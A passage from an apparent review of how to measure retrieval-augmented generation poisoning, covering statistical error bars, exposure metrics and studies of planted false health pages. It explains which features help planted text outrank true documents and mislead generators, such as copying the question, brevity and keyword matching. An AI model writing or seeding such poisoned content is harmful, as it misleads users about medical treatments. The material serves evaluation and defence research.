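Even with a perfect judge, the number of answers can make a result look more precise than it is. With harmful pages on general health questions and neutral wording, Amirshahi and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 had an alignment of 37.7% ± 3.7%, based on 175 answers. They label the second figure a standard deviation, but it matches the standard error for 175 independent answers:

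$$\sqrt{\frac{0.377\times(1-0.377)}{175}}\approx 0.037$$

The answers are not independent, because they come from only 27 questions, with an average of 6.5 harmful pages each. If GPT-4.1 has high confidence that a treatment works, it may answer correctly despite every false page about it, but it may answer incorrectly with every false page about a more obscure treatment. Either way, further pages about the same question add less information than pages about a new question would.

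*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard correction, called the design effect. For groups of $m$ answers, it is

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group, or the share of the total variation that lies between questions. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers, and multiplying the standard error by its square root gives the corrected one.

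The health study doesn't report $\rho$. If it is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, and the standard error rises from 3.7 to 7.1 points. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models that cite sources name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much the result depends on $\rho$.

| Correlation within a question | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
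|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 3.7 | 31% to 45% |
| 0.258 | 72 | 5.7 | 27% to 49% |
| 0.5 | 47 | 7.1 | 24% to 52% |
| 1 | 27 | 9.3 | 19% to 56% |

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes the same number of pages for every question, while the study used between one and ten. Amirshahi and colleagues have published all the responses, so anyone can calculate the correlation instead of assuming it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which automatically adjust for how similar the answers within each group are. Another option is to calculate the interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers.

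The main findings hold after this correction. The drop from 88.9% with no document to 37.7% with a harmful page is far larger than any of these standard errors. But the gap between COVID-19 and general health is less precise than it seems. With harmful pages and neutral wording, it is about 33 points, with a margin of about 11 points either way if the answers are treated as independent. With a correlation of 0.5 in both sets, the margin is about 20 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 12 to 53 points.

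A better way to compare two wordings or two models on the same questions is to calculate the difference in scores for each question and then measure how much those differences vary. A question that is hard with one wording is probably hard with the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty, so the design effect is the wrong correction for this comparison.

Small question sets remain a problem for all of these methods. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. The health study has 27 questions in one set and 22 in the other. Dahal and Xiong's questions share planted passages in groups of ten, so each set of 100 contains only ten groups. Dahal and Xiong resampled by group, and the 95% interval for TrustRAG's net reduction of zero on HotpotQA ran from −12 to 13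 points.

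## Measuring whether a false document is retrieved

Researchers can measure retrieval of a false document without running the generator. They add the document to the collection, run the test questions through the retriever and any reranker, and record where its passages rank. How well the result applies to a deployed system depends mostly on what else is in the collection and on whether the document's writer knew the questions in advance.

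### Four measures from one ranked list

In this invented example, an attacker plants three false passages about Dupixent, and four people ask about the drug in their own words. For each question, the retriever lists its ten best matches and the generator receives the first five.

| Question | Ranks of planted passages | In the top five? | Score margin | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
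| "Can Dupixent treat eczema?" | 1, 4 | Yes | +0.03 | 40% |
| "Does Dupixent help with itchy skin?" | 3 | Yes | −0.04 | 20% |
| "Is dupilumab effective for atopic dermatitis?" | 8 | No | −0.15 | 0% |
| "Will the eczema injection work for my son?" | 6, 7, 9 | No | −0.05 | 0% |

Presence in the top *k* records whether at least one planted passage is among the first *k*. Its average over all questions equals the exposure, but only if *k* is the number of passages the generator receives. Here the exposure is 50%. Presence in the top ten is 100%, which overstates exposure because the generator receives only the first five passages. The last question has the most planted passages in its top ten but none in its context.

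The rank of the first planted passage shows how easily it would drop out of a smaller context. A passage ranked fifth, for example, would be lost if the context were cut from five passages to two. Average ranks can be misleading. The average here is 4.5, which is within the top five, but half of the questions have no planted passage in the context. If no planted passage appears in the recorded list for a question, there is no rank to average, and leaving that question out makes the attack look stronger than it is.

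The score margin is the best planted passage's score minus the best true passage's score. If those are 0.84 and 0.81 for the first question, the margin is 0.03. Margins separate near misses from clear failures, which presence treats alike. But a planted passage doesn't need a positive margin to reach the context, as the second question shows. If $p^*$ is the best planted passage and $s$ is the retriever's score, it gets in whenever fewer than *k* clean passages score higher:

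$$\left|\{p\ \text{clean}: s(q,p)>s(q,p^*)\}\right|<k$$

The distance to the *k*th clean passage therefore better shows whether a small change would add the planted passage to the retrieved results or remove it. Margins are also hard to compare between retrievers because BM25 scores often exceed 10, while cosine similarity, a common dense score, never exceeds 1.

Measuring the share of passages in the context that are false distinguishes one false passage in five from four in five, which recording only whether any false passage is present does not.

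### One system in 432 configurations

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used presence, rank and score margin to compare many versions of one system. They varied seven things and tested every combination:

- the question set (HotpotQA, or MS MARCO, which comes from Bing searches)
- the retriever (BM25, a dense retriever, or a graph retriever that follows links between related documents)
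- the number of passages retrieved (2, 3 or 5)
- the databases (one poisoned, two with one poisoned, or two with both poisoned)
- the passage size (512 or 768 tokens)
- the overlap between passages (64 or 100 tokens)
- the generator (Llama 4 Scout or gpt-oss-120b)

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations. The generator can't affect what the retriever finds, so there are only 216 distinct retrieval configurations.

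They then fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each choice changes a measure on average. The table gives these changes in percentage points. Pereira and colleagues list only the five largest effects on each measure, so "small" means at most 4.0 points for presence and 4.4 for attack success, the smallest effects they list.

| Change | Presence in the top *k* | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
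| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | Small |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | Small |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | None | +16.9 |
| Second database added | Small | −4.4 |
| Second database also poisoned | Small | +6.2 |

Increasing the number of retrieved passages, *k*, brought in planted text more often but had little effect on the answers. The extra passages probably also included true ones, which made the planted text less influential. A researcher who measured only whether planted text was retrieved would have concluded that a larger *k* is much more dangerous.

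The dense retriever shows the opposite pattern. It reduced the presence of planted passages by only 4 points, but it reduced attack success by 7 points and raised the share of correct answers by almost 10. Since it kept out few planted passages, much of its benefit must have come from placing them lower or retrieving better passages around them.

The retriever was a main influence on both exposure and attack success. The study's summary lists it only for exposure, along with the question set and *k*, and lists the generator and the databases as the main influences on attack success. But the retriever affected attack success more than the databases did.

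The generator had the largest effect on attack success. Every answer counted as correct, manipulated or an abstention, so a rise in one share must reduce the other two combined. With gpt-oss-120b, the 17-point rise in manipulated answers came about equally from abstentions (8 points) and correct answers (9 points). Just over half of the graph retriever's improvement consisted of abstentions. A user who gets no answer isn't misled but still doesn't learn whether the treatment works.

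The effect of the retriever depended strongly on the question set, and this interaction was the largest in the study. The graph retriever kept out far more planted passages on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, where presence was nearly 100% for the larger values of *k* regardless of retriever. The average effect of −17 points therefore doesn't predict what the same retriever would do with another collection.

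The method partly explains two of the results for rank. Raising *k* from 2 to 5 worsened the average rank of planted passages by 0.8 places, but with *k* at 2, a retrieved passage can only be first or second. With *k* at 5, passages in third, fourth and fifth place also count towards the average, which can worsen it even if the order of the list never changes. Adding a second database worsened the rank by 1.7 places, and poisoning that database too reversed nearly all of the change. The second database was a copy of the first, so every clean passage that outranked the planted one could appear twice. A database with different documents might have a larger or smaller effect.

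### Passage size and reranking

Pereira and colleagues found no clear difference between passages of 512 and 768 tokens. Each of their planted texts was a single paragraph, which would usually fit into one passage at either size, so splitting would rarely have divided it.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested much smaller passages, of 128, 256 and 512 characters. A token of English text is about four characters, so their largest passages were around a quarter as long as the smallest ones in the factorial study. They measured how much of a document's match to the question survives splitting, using the signal retention rate:

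$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\, s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

The ratio divides the score of the planted document's best passage $c$ by the score of the whole document $D$. For three earlier attacks, the median ratio was about 0.7 with 512-character passages but only 0.30 to 0.34 with 128-character passages. Nie and colleagues estimate that a passage needs a ratio of about 0.7 to get through reranking reliably, and no document from the three attacks reached that level with 128-character passages.

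The median ratio of 0.32 reported for PoisonedRAG, one of the three attacks, is hard to explain. PoisonedRAG normally puts the exact question at the start of the planted text. Many test questions are shorter than 128 characters, so the first passage should consist largely of the question and match it at least as well as the whole document does. The ratio should therefore be near or above 1. Anyone relying on this measure would do well to check it by hand on a few documents.

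In the main comparison, the three earlier attacks succeeded for 84% to 96% of questions in the simple system without splitting or reranking, depending on the attack, question set and generator. They succeeded for 12% to 37% in the system with both steps. Nie and colleagues call this difference a realism gap in how researchers evaluate attacks on RAG.

The success rates in the simple system may be too high. With PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 88% and an accuracy of 33%. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the answers counted as both correct and successfully attacked. But the accuracy figures also support the finding. In the system with both steps, GPT-4o's accuracy was 45% without an attack and 40% under one, as expected if most of the planted text never reached the model.

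The comparison adds splitting and reranking at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The two steps are also not a general defence, since a new attack that the study designed with both in mind succeeded for at least 89% of questions in the full system. This attack did somewhat worse with small passages. When the system split documents before encoding them, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on Natural Questions was 80% to 85% with 128-character passages and 89% to 94% with 512-character passages.

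These results come from a preprint that gives inconsistent figures for the effect of removing one component of the new attack. Performance drops by 19 percentage points according to the text, but by 49 according to the table. The broad fall in the older attacks' performance doesn't depend on that table, but another group needs to confirm it.

### Competition from true documents

Only passages that score higher than a planted one can push it down the ranking. Adding a million pages about football to a medical collection would not change the rank of the false Dupixent passage, but adding five hospital pages that match the question better could remove it from the context.

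This makes small test collections risky. Suppose 199 clean passages outrank the false one in the full collection, so it never reaches the generator. A researcher who tests on a random 1% of the collection would keep about two of those 199. The false passage would then be in the top five about 95% of the time, so the attack's exposure would be about 95% in the test but zero in the real system. Pereira and colleagues used a curated subset of their two question sets and don't report how many passages the retriever searched, so it's unclear how far this affects their figures.

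Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five question sets, searching complete collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each of the 100 target questions, they then added either 5 or 30 true texts supporting the correct answer and repeated the tests. The retriever passed five texts to GPT-4o-mini.

They report an F1 score for retrieval, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that the retriever found. If the attacker plants $M$ texts for a question and $h$ of them are among the $k$ retrieved, it simplifies to

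$$F_1=\frac{2h}{k+M}$$

F1 can equal 1 only if $h$, $k$ and $M$ are all equal. Several attacks scored 1.00 on HotpotQA with $k = 5$, so they must have planted five texts per question. In that case, F1 is $h/5$, the poisoned share of the context. The table uses this reading for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK. CorruptRAG-AK is designed to make each planted text effective by itself.

| | Original collection | 5 true texts added per question | 30 true texts added per question |
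|---|---|---|---|
| **PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions** | | | |
| Share of the context | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| Attack success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| **CorruptRAG-AK, Natural Questions** | | | |
| Share of the context | 95% | 40% | 17% |
| Attack success | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| **PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO** | | | |
| Share of the context | 93% | 57% | 27% |
| Attack success | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| **CorruptRAG-AK, MS MARCO** | | | |
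| Share of the context | 95% | 69% | 48% |
| Attack success | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Attack success fell sharply on the expanded sets. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions dropped from 62% to 11% after five texts were added for each of 100 questions. Those 500 texts enlarged the collection by only about 0.02%, so its size can't explain the drop. The new texts competed directly with the planted ones for the top five places. Before any attack, the retriever found only one correct text among the top five for most of the original questions, so planted texts had faced little competition.

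Competition from true texts also reduced the influence of the planted texts that remained in the context. With five true texts added on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the context halved, but its success fell by more than four-fifths. CorruptRAG-AK had a slightly smaller share than PoisonedRAG and succeeded more than four times as often, so share of the context can't explain the difference between the two attacks.

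Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a collection can passively protect a RAG system. Their test probably exaggerates this protection, because they had GPT-4o-mini write the true texts and put the exact target question at the start of each. Real hospital pages don't begin with a patient's exact question. A more realistic test would group questions by how many true passages the retriever already finds for them and report exposure for each group. Questions about common treatments would probably have many such passages, and questions about obscure ones very few.

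In the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks worked about equally well for every value of *k*, the number of passages retrieved, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded collections, a larger *k* brought in more planted texts but generally didn't make the attacks more successful, because it also brought in more true texts. This fits the factorial study, where a larger *k* increased exposure much more than it increased wrong answers.

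### Planted text that contains the test question

The planted texts had a similar advantage. In the factorial study, each one opened with a sentence containing the exact question the researchers later asked. PoisonedRAG's texts in the benchmark also contained the question being asked. A retriever that looks for text similar to the question will almost always rank such a passage highly, so the researchers came close to assuming perfect retrieval even though they ran a real retriever on a real collection.

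A high exposure rate from such a test applies to an attacker who can predict the wording of the question. That is realistic for a question like "Can Dupixent treat eczema?", since many people probably type something close to it, but less realistic for a long message that describes a child's symptoms and mentions the drug at the end.

At the other extreme, the attacker makes no effort to match any question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, tested this on 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests, and reports that retrievers never returned unoptimised malicious text for natural questions. The malicious texts were hidden instructions, so the result may not carry over to false answers. By contrast, the passages that Zou and colleagues wrote without regard to retrieval took almost half the places in the context.

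#### Rewording the question

Researchers often paraphrase the question to check whether an attack depends on its exact wording. Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question before retrieval. On Natural Questions, the success rates of the seven attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer changed by −5 to +9 points, so these attacks did not need an exact match with the question.

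But a paraphrased question usually keeps the names and other rare words that matter most for retrieval, such as "Dupixent". Rewording can also make a retriever miss true passages, as Perçin and colleagues found. If the true and planted passages both score lower, the planted one may keep its rank.

A harder test in the same benchmark placed the question at the end of a five-turn conversation. The last turn used words like "it" in place of the names, and the system rewrote it as a complete question before searching. Attacks were less effective here. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewriting, which made the planted texts harder to retrieve. But the generator also received the conversation history, which may explain some of the difference.

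#### Removing the question from the planted text

Researchers can also keep the test question fixed and vary the planted text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that cause soft failures, which are fluent but noncommittal answers. For each question, they planted one text containing the exact question, an introduction on the same subject, and the misleading part, in that order. They then removed the first part, or the first two, and repeated the test on HotpotQA with a dense retriever and Llama 2 7B.

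| Planted text | In the top five | In first place | Soft failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.7% | 94.9% | 80.8% |
| Without the question | 71.0% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Without the question and introduction | 68.5% | 30.2% | 71.8% |

When the question was removed, the rate at which the false document appeared in the top five fell by 28 points, and the rate at which it ranked first fell by 59. Removing the question would therefore have protected a system that passes only one passage to the model much more than one that passes five.

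The share of questions for which the attack spoiled the answer fell by 19 points, from 93.6% to 74.4%. This total includes soft failures, which fell by only 6 points, and outright refusals, which the study counts separately and which fell from 12.8% to zero. Soft failures alone therefore understate how much the exact question matters.

In the second row, the planted text caused soft failures for 74.4% of questions even though it was in the top five for only 71.0%. This may be because Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues gave the generator six passages during attacks, so that the planted text wouldn't push out a true one. A planted text in sixth place would then reach the generator without counting as present. The two rates may also come from different sets of questions. After exclusions, 78 questions remained for this model and retriever, and no whole number out of 78 rounds to 71.0%. Researchers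 should measure presence at the same *k*, and on the same questions, as the answers.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also tested paraphrased questions with another dense retriever. On Natural Questions, the planted text appeared in the top five results for 97.8% of the original questions and 93.5% of the paraphrases. On HotpotQA, it appeared for 100% of both. This shows only that one planted text can affect several wordings of the same question, though they take it as evidence that one text can affect several related questions on the same topic.

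The removal test has the same limit. It removes the question from the planted text, but the language model that wrote the rest had been given the question. The test therefore measures how much exposure depends on copying the question, but not how much depends on knowing it.

#### Questions the author has never seen

To measure how much a false page benefits from advance knowledge of users' wording, a researcher could collect questions about Dupixent from 50 people and show the page's writer the questions from 25 of them. Exposure on the other 25 people's questions would estimate exposure for new users, and the difference between the two halves would measure the benefit. Splitting by person works better than splitting the questions at random, because questions from the same person may share phrases.

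Harmful pages found in the wild were not written for the test, but those judged in TREC's collections are probably still retrieved more often than an ordinary harmful page on the same subject. Most of the judged pages come from the results of participating search systems, so some retriever had already returned them for those same questions. A researcher who wants a fair estimate would need to sample harmful pages from the whole collection, including those that no search system ranked highly.

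## Separating retriever bias from the supply of documents

False passages can fill a context because the retriever ranks them higher or because there are so many of them. Both may have happened in a test by Amirshahi and colleagues, who split health documents into segments and had MonoT5, a reranker, pick the best ten for each question. Adversarial segments took about 92% of the places for the COVID-19 questions and 94% for the general health questions, but 79% and 77% of the documents, respectively, were adversarial before MonoT5 scored them.

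To work out how much the reranker added, it helps to know what retrievers and rerankers favour when supply plays no part.

### Short, early and literal text

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested dense retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in one feature. They built the pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts and the sentences that state them. They used templates to turn the facts into questions, such as where a person was educated, and each test used 250 questions.

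| Feature | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence, then more of the article |
| Position | Answer at the start | Answer at the end |
| Exact wording | Same form of the name as in the question | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Answer, plus two sentences that name the subject | Answer, plus two sentences that don't |

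Both documents in each pair contain the answer, so a retriever that measured only usefulness would score them about equally. In a fifth test, one document contained the answer and the other only named the subject. Most of the retrievers preferred the document with the answer, but often less consistently than they preferred short text or an early mention. The version of Contriever trained without human relevance labels preferred the document without the answer.

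Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as *t* statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. For the retriever Dragon+, matching a short name exactly gave a *t* of 16.6. With 250 pairs, the average difference was about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the differences ($16.6/\sqrt{250}$). The preference is therefore very consistent, but *t* doesn't measure how many places a passage would move in a ranking, because that depends on how closely the other passages score.

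A further test combined several features. In each pair, one document repeated the subject's name but never gave the answer, while the other gave the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. Eight retrievers selected the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250 pairs (1 to 20 pairs). This is close to a worst case, because few real passages surround an answer with text about something else.

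When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers preferred it every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the document with the true answer, but did worse with the false-answer document than with no document. The version without an answer left accuracy near the no-document level, so it did harm mainly by taking the place of a better document.

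A false page about Dupixent would probably have most of the features retrievers favour without special effort. Someone who writes a page to answer one question tends to keep it short, name the drug at once and use everyday words. A hospital's page may cover dosage and side effects first.

Retriever preferences of this kind can affect the generated answer. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares four versions of one retriever, trained on data with different answer positions, using the same generator, prompt and collection. With one retrieved passage, an index of how much accuracy depended on the answer's position was 0.448 for the worst of the versions trained on skewed data and 0.104 for the version trained on balanced data. With five passages, the values were 0.335 and 0.055, so a larger context reduced the dependence on position but did not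 remove it.

### Machine-written text

Some retrievers also rank text written by language models above human-written text with a similar meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) credits Dai and colleagues with early evidence of this "source bias" in 2024. If the bias were universal, a false page written by a language model would have an advantage over a hospital's human-written page, regardless of the claims on either page.

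One explanation for retrievers' bias toward machine-written text is that retrievers and language models have similar architectures. Another is that retrievers favour low-perplexity text, whose words a language model can easily predict. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* instead attributes the bias to relevance labels. If the passages labelled relevant tend to share surface features with machine-written text, the retriever learns to give higher scores to text with those features.

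Later evidence also points to training as a source of the bias. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), training on MS MARCO consistently moved retrievers towards machine-written text, training on NQ320K moved them towards human text, and training on SciFact had no consistent effect. Perplexity didn't predict these preferences well. Researchers therefore can't assume that a given retriever is biased, or in which direction.

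In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured supply and exposure separately. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions, they collected ten pages through Google and added machine-written ones, one at a time, until there were twenty. In one version, GPT-5-nano combined the original pages into search-optimised articles. In the other, it wrote an article without using those pages and then replaced facts with plausible false ones.

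A simple way to take supply into account is to compare the balance of two kinds of document before and after ranking:

$$\text{preference ratio}=\frac{a_k/b_k}{a_0/b_0}$$

Here $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the numbers of each kind among the candidates, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers in the top *k*. A ratio of 1 means no preference. With twenty machine-written pages and ten original ones, the starting balance is 2 to 1, and the ratios follow from the shares that Yu and colleagues report:

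| Added pages and ranker | Share of candidates | Share of the top ten | Preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised, BM25 | 67% | 81% | 2.1 |
| Search-optimised, language model | 67% | 80% | 2.0 |
| False, BM25 | 67% | 19% | 0.12 |
| False, language model | 67% | 0.1% | Below 0.001 |

The same model wrote both kinds of page, so machine authorship alone can't explain why one kind ranked high and the other low. BM25 doesn't measure style beyond words and length, yet it favoured the search-optimised pages as much as the language model did. Their advantage probably came from their vocabulary, because Yu and colleagues had the model that wrote them include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

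BM25 ranked false pages lower than chance would have. There were twice as many false pages as original pages, so a random choice would have filled 67% of the top ten with false pages, but they took only 19% of BM25's. The paper describes BM25 as critically vulnerable because of that 19%. The exposure is real, but BM25 let some false pages through because there were so many of them.

The false pages also had little measurable influence. They made up 0.5% of the documents that the answers cited, although a model can use a page without citing it. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Accuracy varied almost as much with the language-model ranker, between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though false pages filled at most 0.1% of the places, so most of the BM25 drop could be due to chance.

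### Pages that rank well and also mislead

The false pages in that experiment lost to the original ones. The adversarial pages in the health study had a much better record. Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, created them and compared each one with every helpful page for the same question. Their main measure is the share of the $n$ helpful pages that an adversarial page $\tilde d$ outranks, averaged over all adversarial pages of the same kind:

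$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s(q,\tilde d)>s(q,d_i)\right]$$

This measure compares pages one against one, so it captures the retriever's preference and doesn't rise when more adversarial pages of the same quality are added. Bigdeli and colleagues used four rankers, including MonoT5. The table shows their results alongside GPT-4.1's alignment on neutral general health questions when the context contained only one kind of page.

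| Kind of page | Helpful pages outranked | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | Up to 99.2% | 4.4% |
| FSAP-IntraQ | Comparable to Liar | 6.1% |
| FSAP-InterQ | About 90% on average, up to 97.2% | 20.5% |
| Fact-Inversion | 59% to 72% | 34.5% |
| Rewriter | Often below 50% | 60.7% |
| Paraphraser | Often below 50% | 62.9% |

The kinds of page that ranked highest also misled GPT-4.1 most, though six kinds are too few to establish a general rule. In the single-document results, average alignment was 32% across all six kinds, which had equal numbers of pages, and 10% across the three highest-ranked kinds. A researcher who filled contexts by hand with equal numbers of each kind would therefore use milder misinformation than these rankers would select.

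#### Why correlation changes the estimate

If $e$ is a page's exposure and $i$ is the share of wrong answers when the page is in the context, the average harm over a set of pages is

$$\overline{e\,i}=\bar e\,\bar i+\operatorname{cov}(e,i)$$

The covariance is positive when the pages that reach the context most often also mislead the generator most often. In the earlier invented example, page A had an exposure of 80% and misled the generator 30% of the time, while page B had 20% and 90%. The average exposure is 50% and the average misleading rate is 60%, which multiply to 30%. Multiplying the two figures for each page first and then averaging gives the true value, 21%, which is lower because the more convincing page reached fewer contexts. If one page had both high figures and the other had both low ones, the true value would be 39%.

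Multiplying an average exposure from one study by an average influence from another can therefore give an answer that is too high or too low. For the six kinds of health page, it seems likely to be too low. Yu and colleagues' results don't help settle the general question, because only one of their two kinds of page was written to mislead.

#### What the rankers rewarded

Liar pages could have beaten helpful ones because they were false, because a machine wrote them, or because that machine was given the question. Bigdeli and colleagues compared them only with helpful pages from the original collections, so their main results can't separate these explanations.

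Machine style wasn't enough to make a page rank highly in their tests, since the Rewriter and Paraphraser pages, also written by a language model, often ranked below the human-written harmful pages. Falsehood doesn't seem to have been necessary. When a DeepSeek model wrote FSAP-InterQ pages about COVID-19, GPT-4o judged that only 31% took the intended wrong side, yet the pages outranked more than 94.9% of the helpful ones, on average, with every ranker.

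Liar pages most likely outrank human-written ones because the model that wrote them was given the question. The rankers scored each page against TREC's short query and longer description combined, and the prompt for Liar pages contained both. To test this, a researcher could have the same model write helpful pages from the same information, with only the required answer reversed. If those pages also outrank the human-written ones, falsehood isn't why the Liar pages rank higher.

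#### Measuring what the generator finds convincing

Researchers can use an older method to study ranking and persuasion on the same pairs of texts. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gives a model a disputed yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one for each side, and records which side the answer supports. It repeats the test with the paragraphs in the opposite order, since order can affect the result. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these tests in which the answer supports its side.

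When asked whether a paragraph was persuasive, a model gave replies that had little correlation with whether the paragraph changed its answers. A researcher therefore can't choose "convincing" pages for a test by asking the generator to rate them.

A search had already selected the paragraphs in these contests. Their win rates therefore measure how convincing a text is among retrieved texts, and text that the search missed might behave differently. To estimate the correlation between exposure and influence, a researcher would need to sample pages from the whole candidate set and record the ranker's score and the win rate for each.

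### Distracting passages and their position

Park and Lee found that passages can mislead a model even if they don't answer the question. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) supports an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers cause more errors than those from weak ones. A better retriever can therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, while the ones it does return are more harmful.

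How well a retriever ranks passages is linked to how much those passages influence the answer, even when nobody has attacked the system. If a researcher builds a context from one true page, one false page and eight random pages, the random pages will probably do less damage than the passages a strong retriever would have returned. Taking the eight from that retriever's results would be more realistic and would give a better baseline, because some of the wrong answers would have occurred without the false page.

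Such passages are common. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten for over 60% of queries. They used this to explain why the order of passages in the prompt often matters a great deal in controlled tests but had only a marginal effect on contexts from real retrieval systems. (This is a bias of the generator, unlike the retrievers' preference for answers near the start of a document.)

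Moving the one relevant passage to a favourable position can only help in a controlled test, but in a retrieved context a distracting passage may occupy that position instead, and the gains and losses largely cancel. Cuconasu and colleagues found that ordering passages to suit the model's positional preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

That result may not hold for an attack that ranks unusually well. If false pages regularly take the first few places, a generator that favours early passages would also favour false ones, and the effect of order would not average out. A researcher can check this by recording which kinds of passage occupy each place before deciding whether to ignore order.

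### Nine places out of ten

The health study's design determined the mix of pages in its reranked pool. Bigdeli and colleagues wrote six adversarial pages for every helpful one. The average COVID-19 question had 8.8 helpful pages, 5.5 harmful ones and about 53 adversarial ones, and the general health questions had similar numbers.

| | COVID-19 (2020) | General health (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial documents | 1,158 of 1,472 (79%) | 1,374 of 1,778 (77%) |
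| Adversarial segments in the top ten | 92% | 94% |
| Helpful documents | 13% | 13% |
| Helpful segments in the top ten | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful documents | 8% | 10% |
| Harmful segments in the top ten | 3% | 2% |

If MonoT5 had chosen the ten documents at random, about eight would have been adversarial, but just over nine were. By this count, the supply of adversarial documents accounts for most of the ten places, and MonoT5's preference for them accounts for between one and two.

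The preference is still substantial. Adversarial pages outnumbered helpful ones by 6 to 1 among the documents and by about 18 to 1 in the top ten, which gives a preference ratio of about 3 for both sets of questions. This ratio is an average across kinds of adversarial page, and MonoT5 probably favoured the Liar and FSAP pages strongly and the reworded pages much less, if at all. There were about 26 Liar and FSAP pages per question, enough to fill the top ten more than twice. Amirshahi and colleagues don't report how many segments of each kind were chosen.

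#### Documents and segments

These calculations count documents before ranking but segments after it, and one page can yield several overlapping segments. A 1,280-word page yields four. If every human-written page were that long and every adversarial page fit into one segment, only 48% of the COVID-19 segments and 46% of the general health segments would be adversarial before ranking. The reranker would then have raised the adversarial share by more than 40 points, and the preference ratio for adversarial over helpful segments would be about 12 instead of 3.

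These lengths are invented, and counting every segment can overstate the supply of relevant text. The last part of a long news article may have nothing to do with the treatment, so it adds to the count but is unlikely to be retrieved. The most useful starting figure would be the number of segments of each kind that address the question. Without it, we can't tell from the available counts whether supply or retriever bias contributed more.

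#### Is retrieval the main weakness?

With these pools, GPT-4.1's alignment on general health was at most 17.3%, which matches 4 right answers out of 23. On COVID-19 it was 43.7% for consistent wording, which matches 7 out of 16, and 24.9% for both neutral and inconsistent wording, which matches 4 out of 16. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that retrieval is "the primary bottleneck in RAG pipelines".

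There is a good argument for part of this claim. The candidates included almost nine helpful pages per question, so a reranker that put helpful pages first could have filled most of the context with them. GPT-4.1 rarely made errors when eight of the ten segments were helpful. Better ranking could therefore have prevented most of the errors, even with the same supply of false pages.

But the test doesn't show that ordinary retrieval produces such contexts. MonoT5 selected from a set that the researchers had assembled, with no first-stage search and no competing documents from the rest of the web collection. If an attacker had planted one page that fitted into a single segment, it could have filled at most one of the ten places, however highly the reranker scored it.

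The pool test also doesn't show that retrieval is a greater weakness than generation. A wrong answer required MonoT5 to select the false segments and GPT-4.1 to base its answer on them. The test used only one reranker and one generator, so it can't show whether replacing the reranker or the generator would have prevented more errors. Amirshahi and colleagues also write that models rarely recover once malicious content reaches the top ranks, which is as much a weakness of the generator as of the retriever.

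A researcher could separate supply from preference by planting one, two, five and ten false pages per question and ranking each set with MonoT5, with another reranker and in random order. The random order would show the effect of supply alone, and comparing each reranker's order with it would show that reranker's preferences. Giving every resulting context to the same generators would then show how much those preferences change the answers. The MonoT5 pool could be little worse than the random one, because eight false segments may already be enough to mislead GPT-4.1, or much worse, because a random choice would include more of the reworded pages, which did the least damage.

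## Running the whole pipeline and comparing it with the fixed-context result

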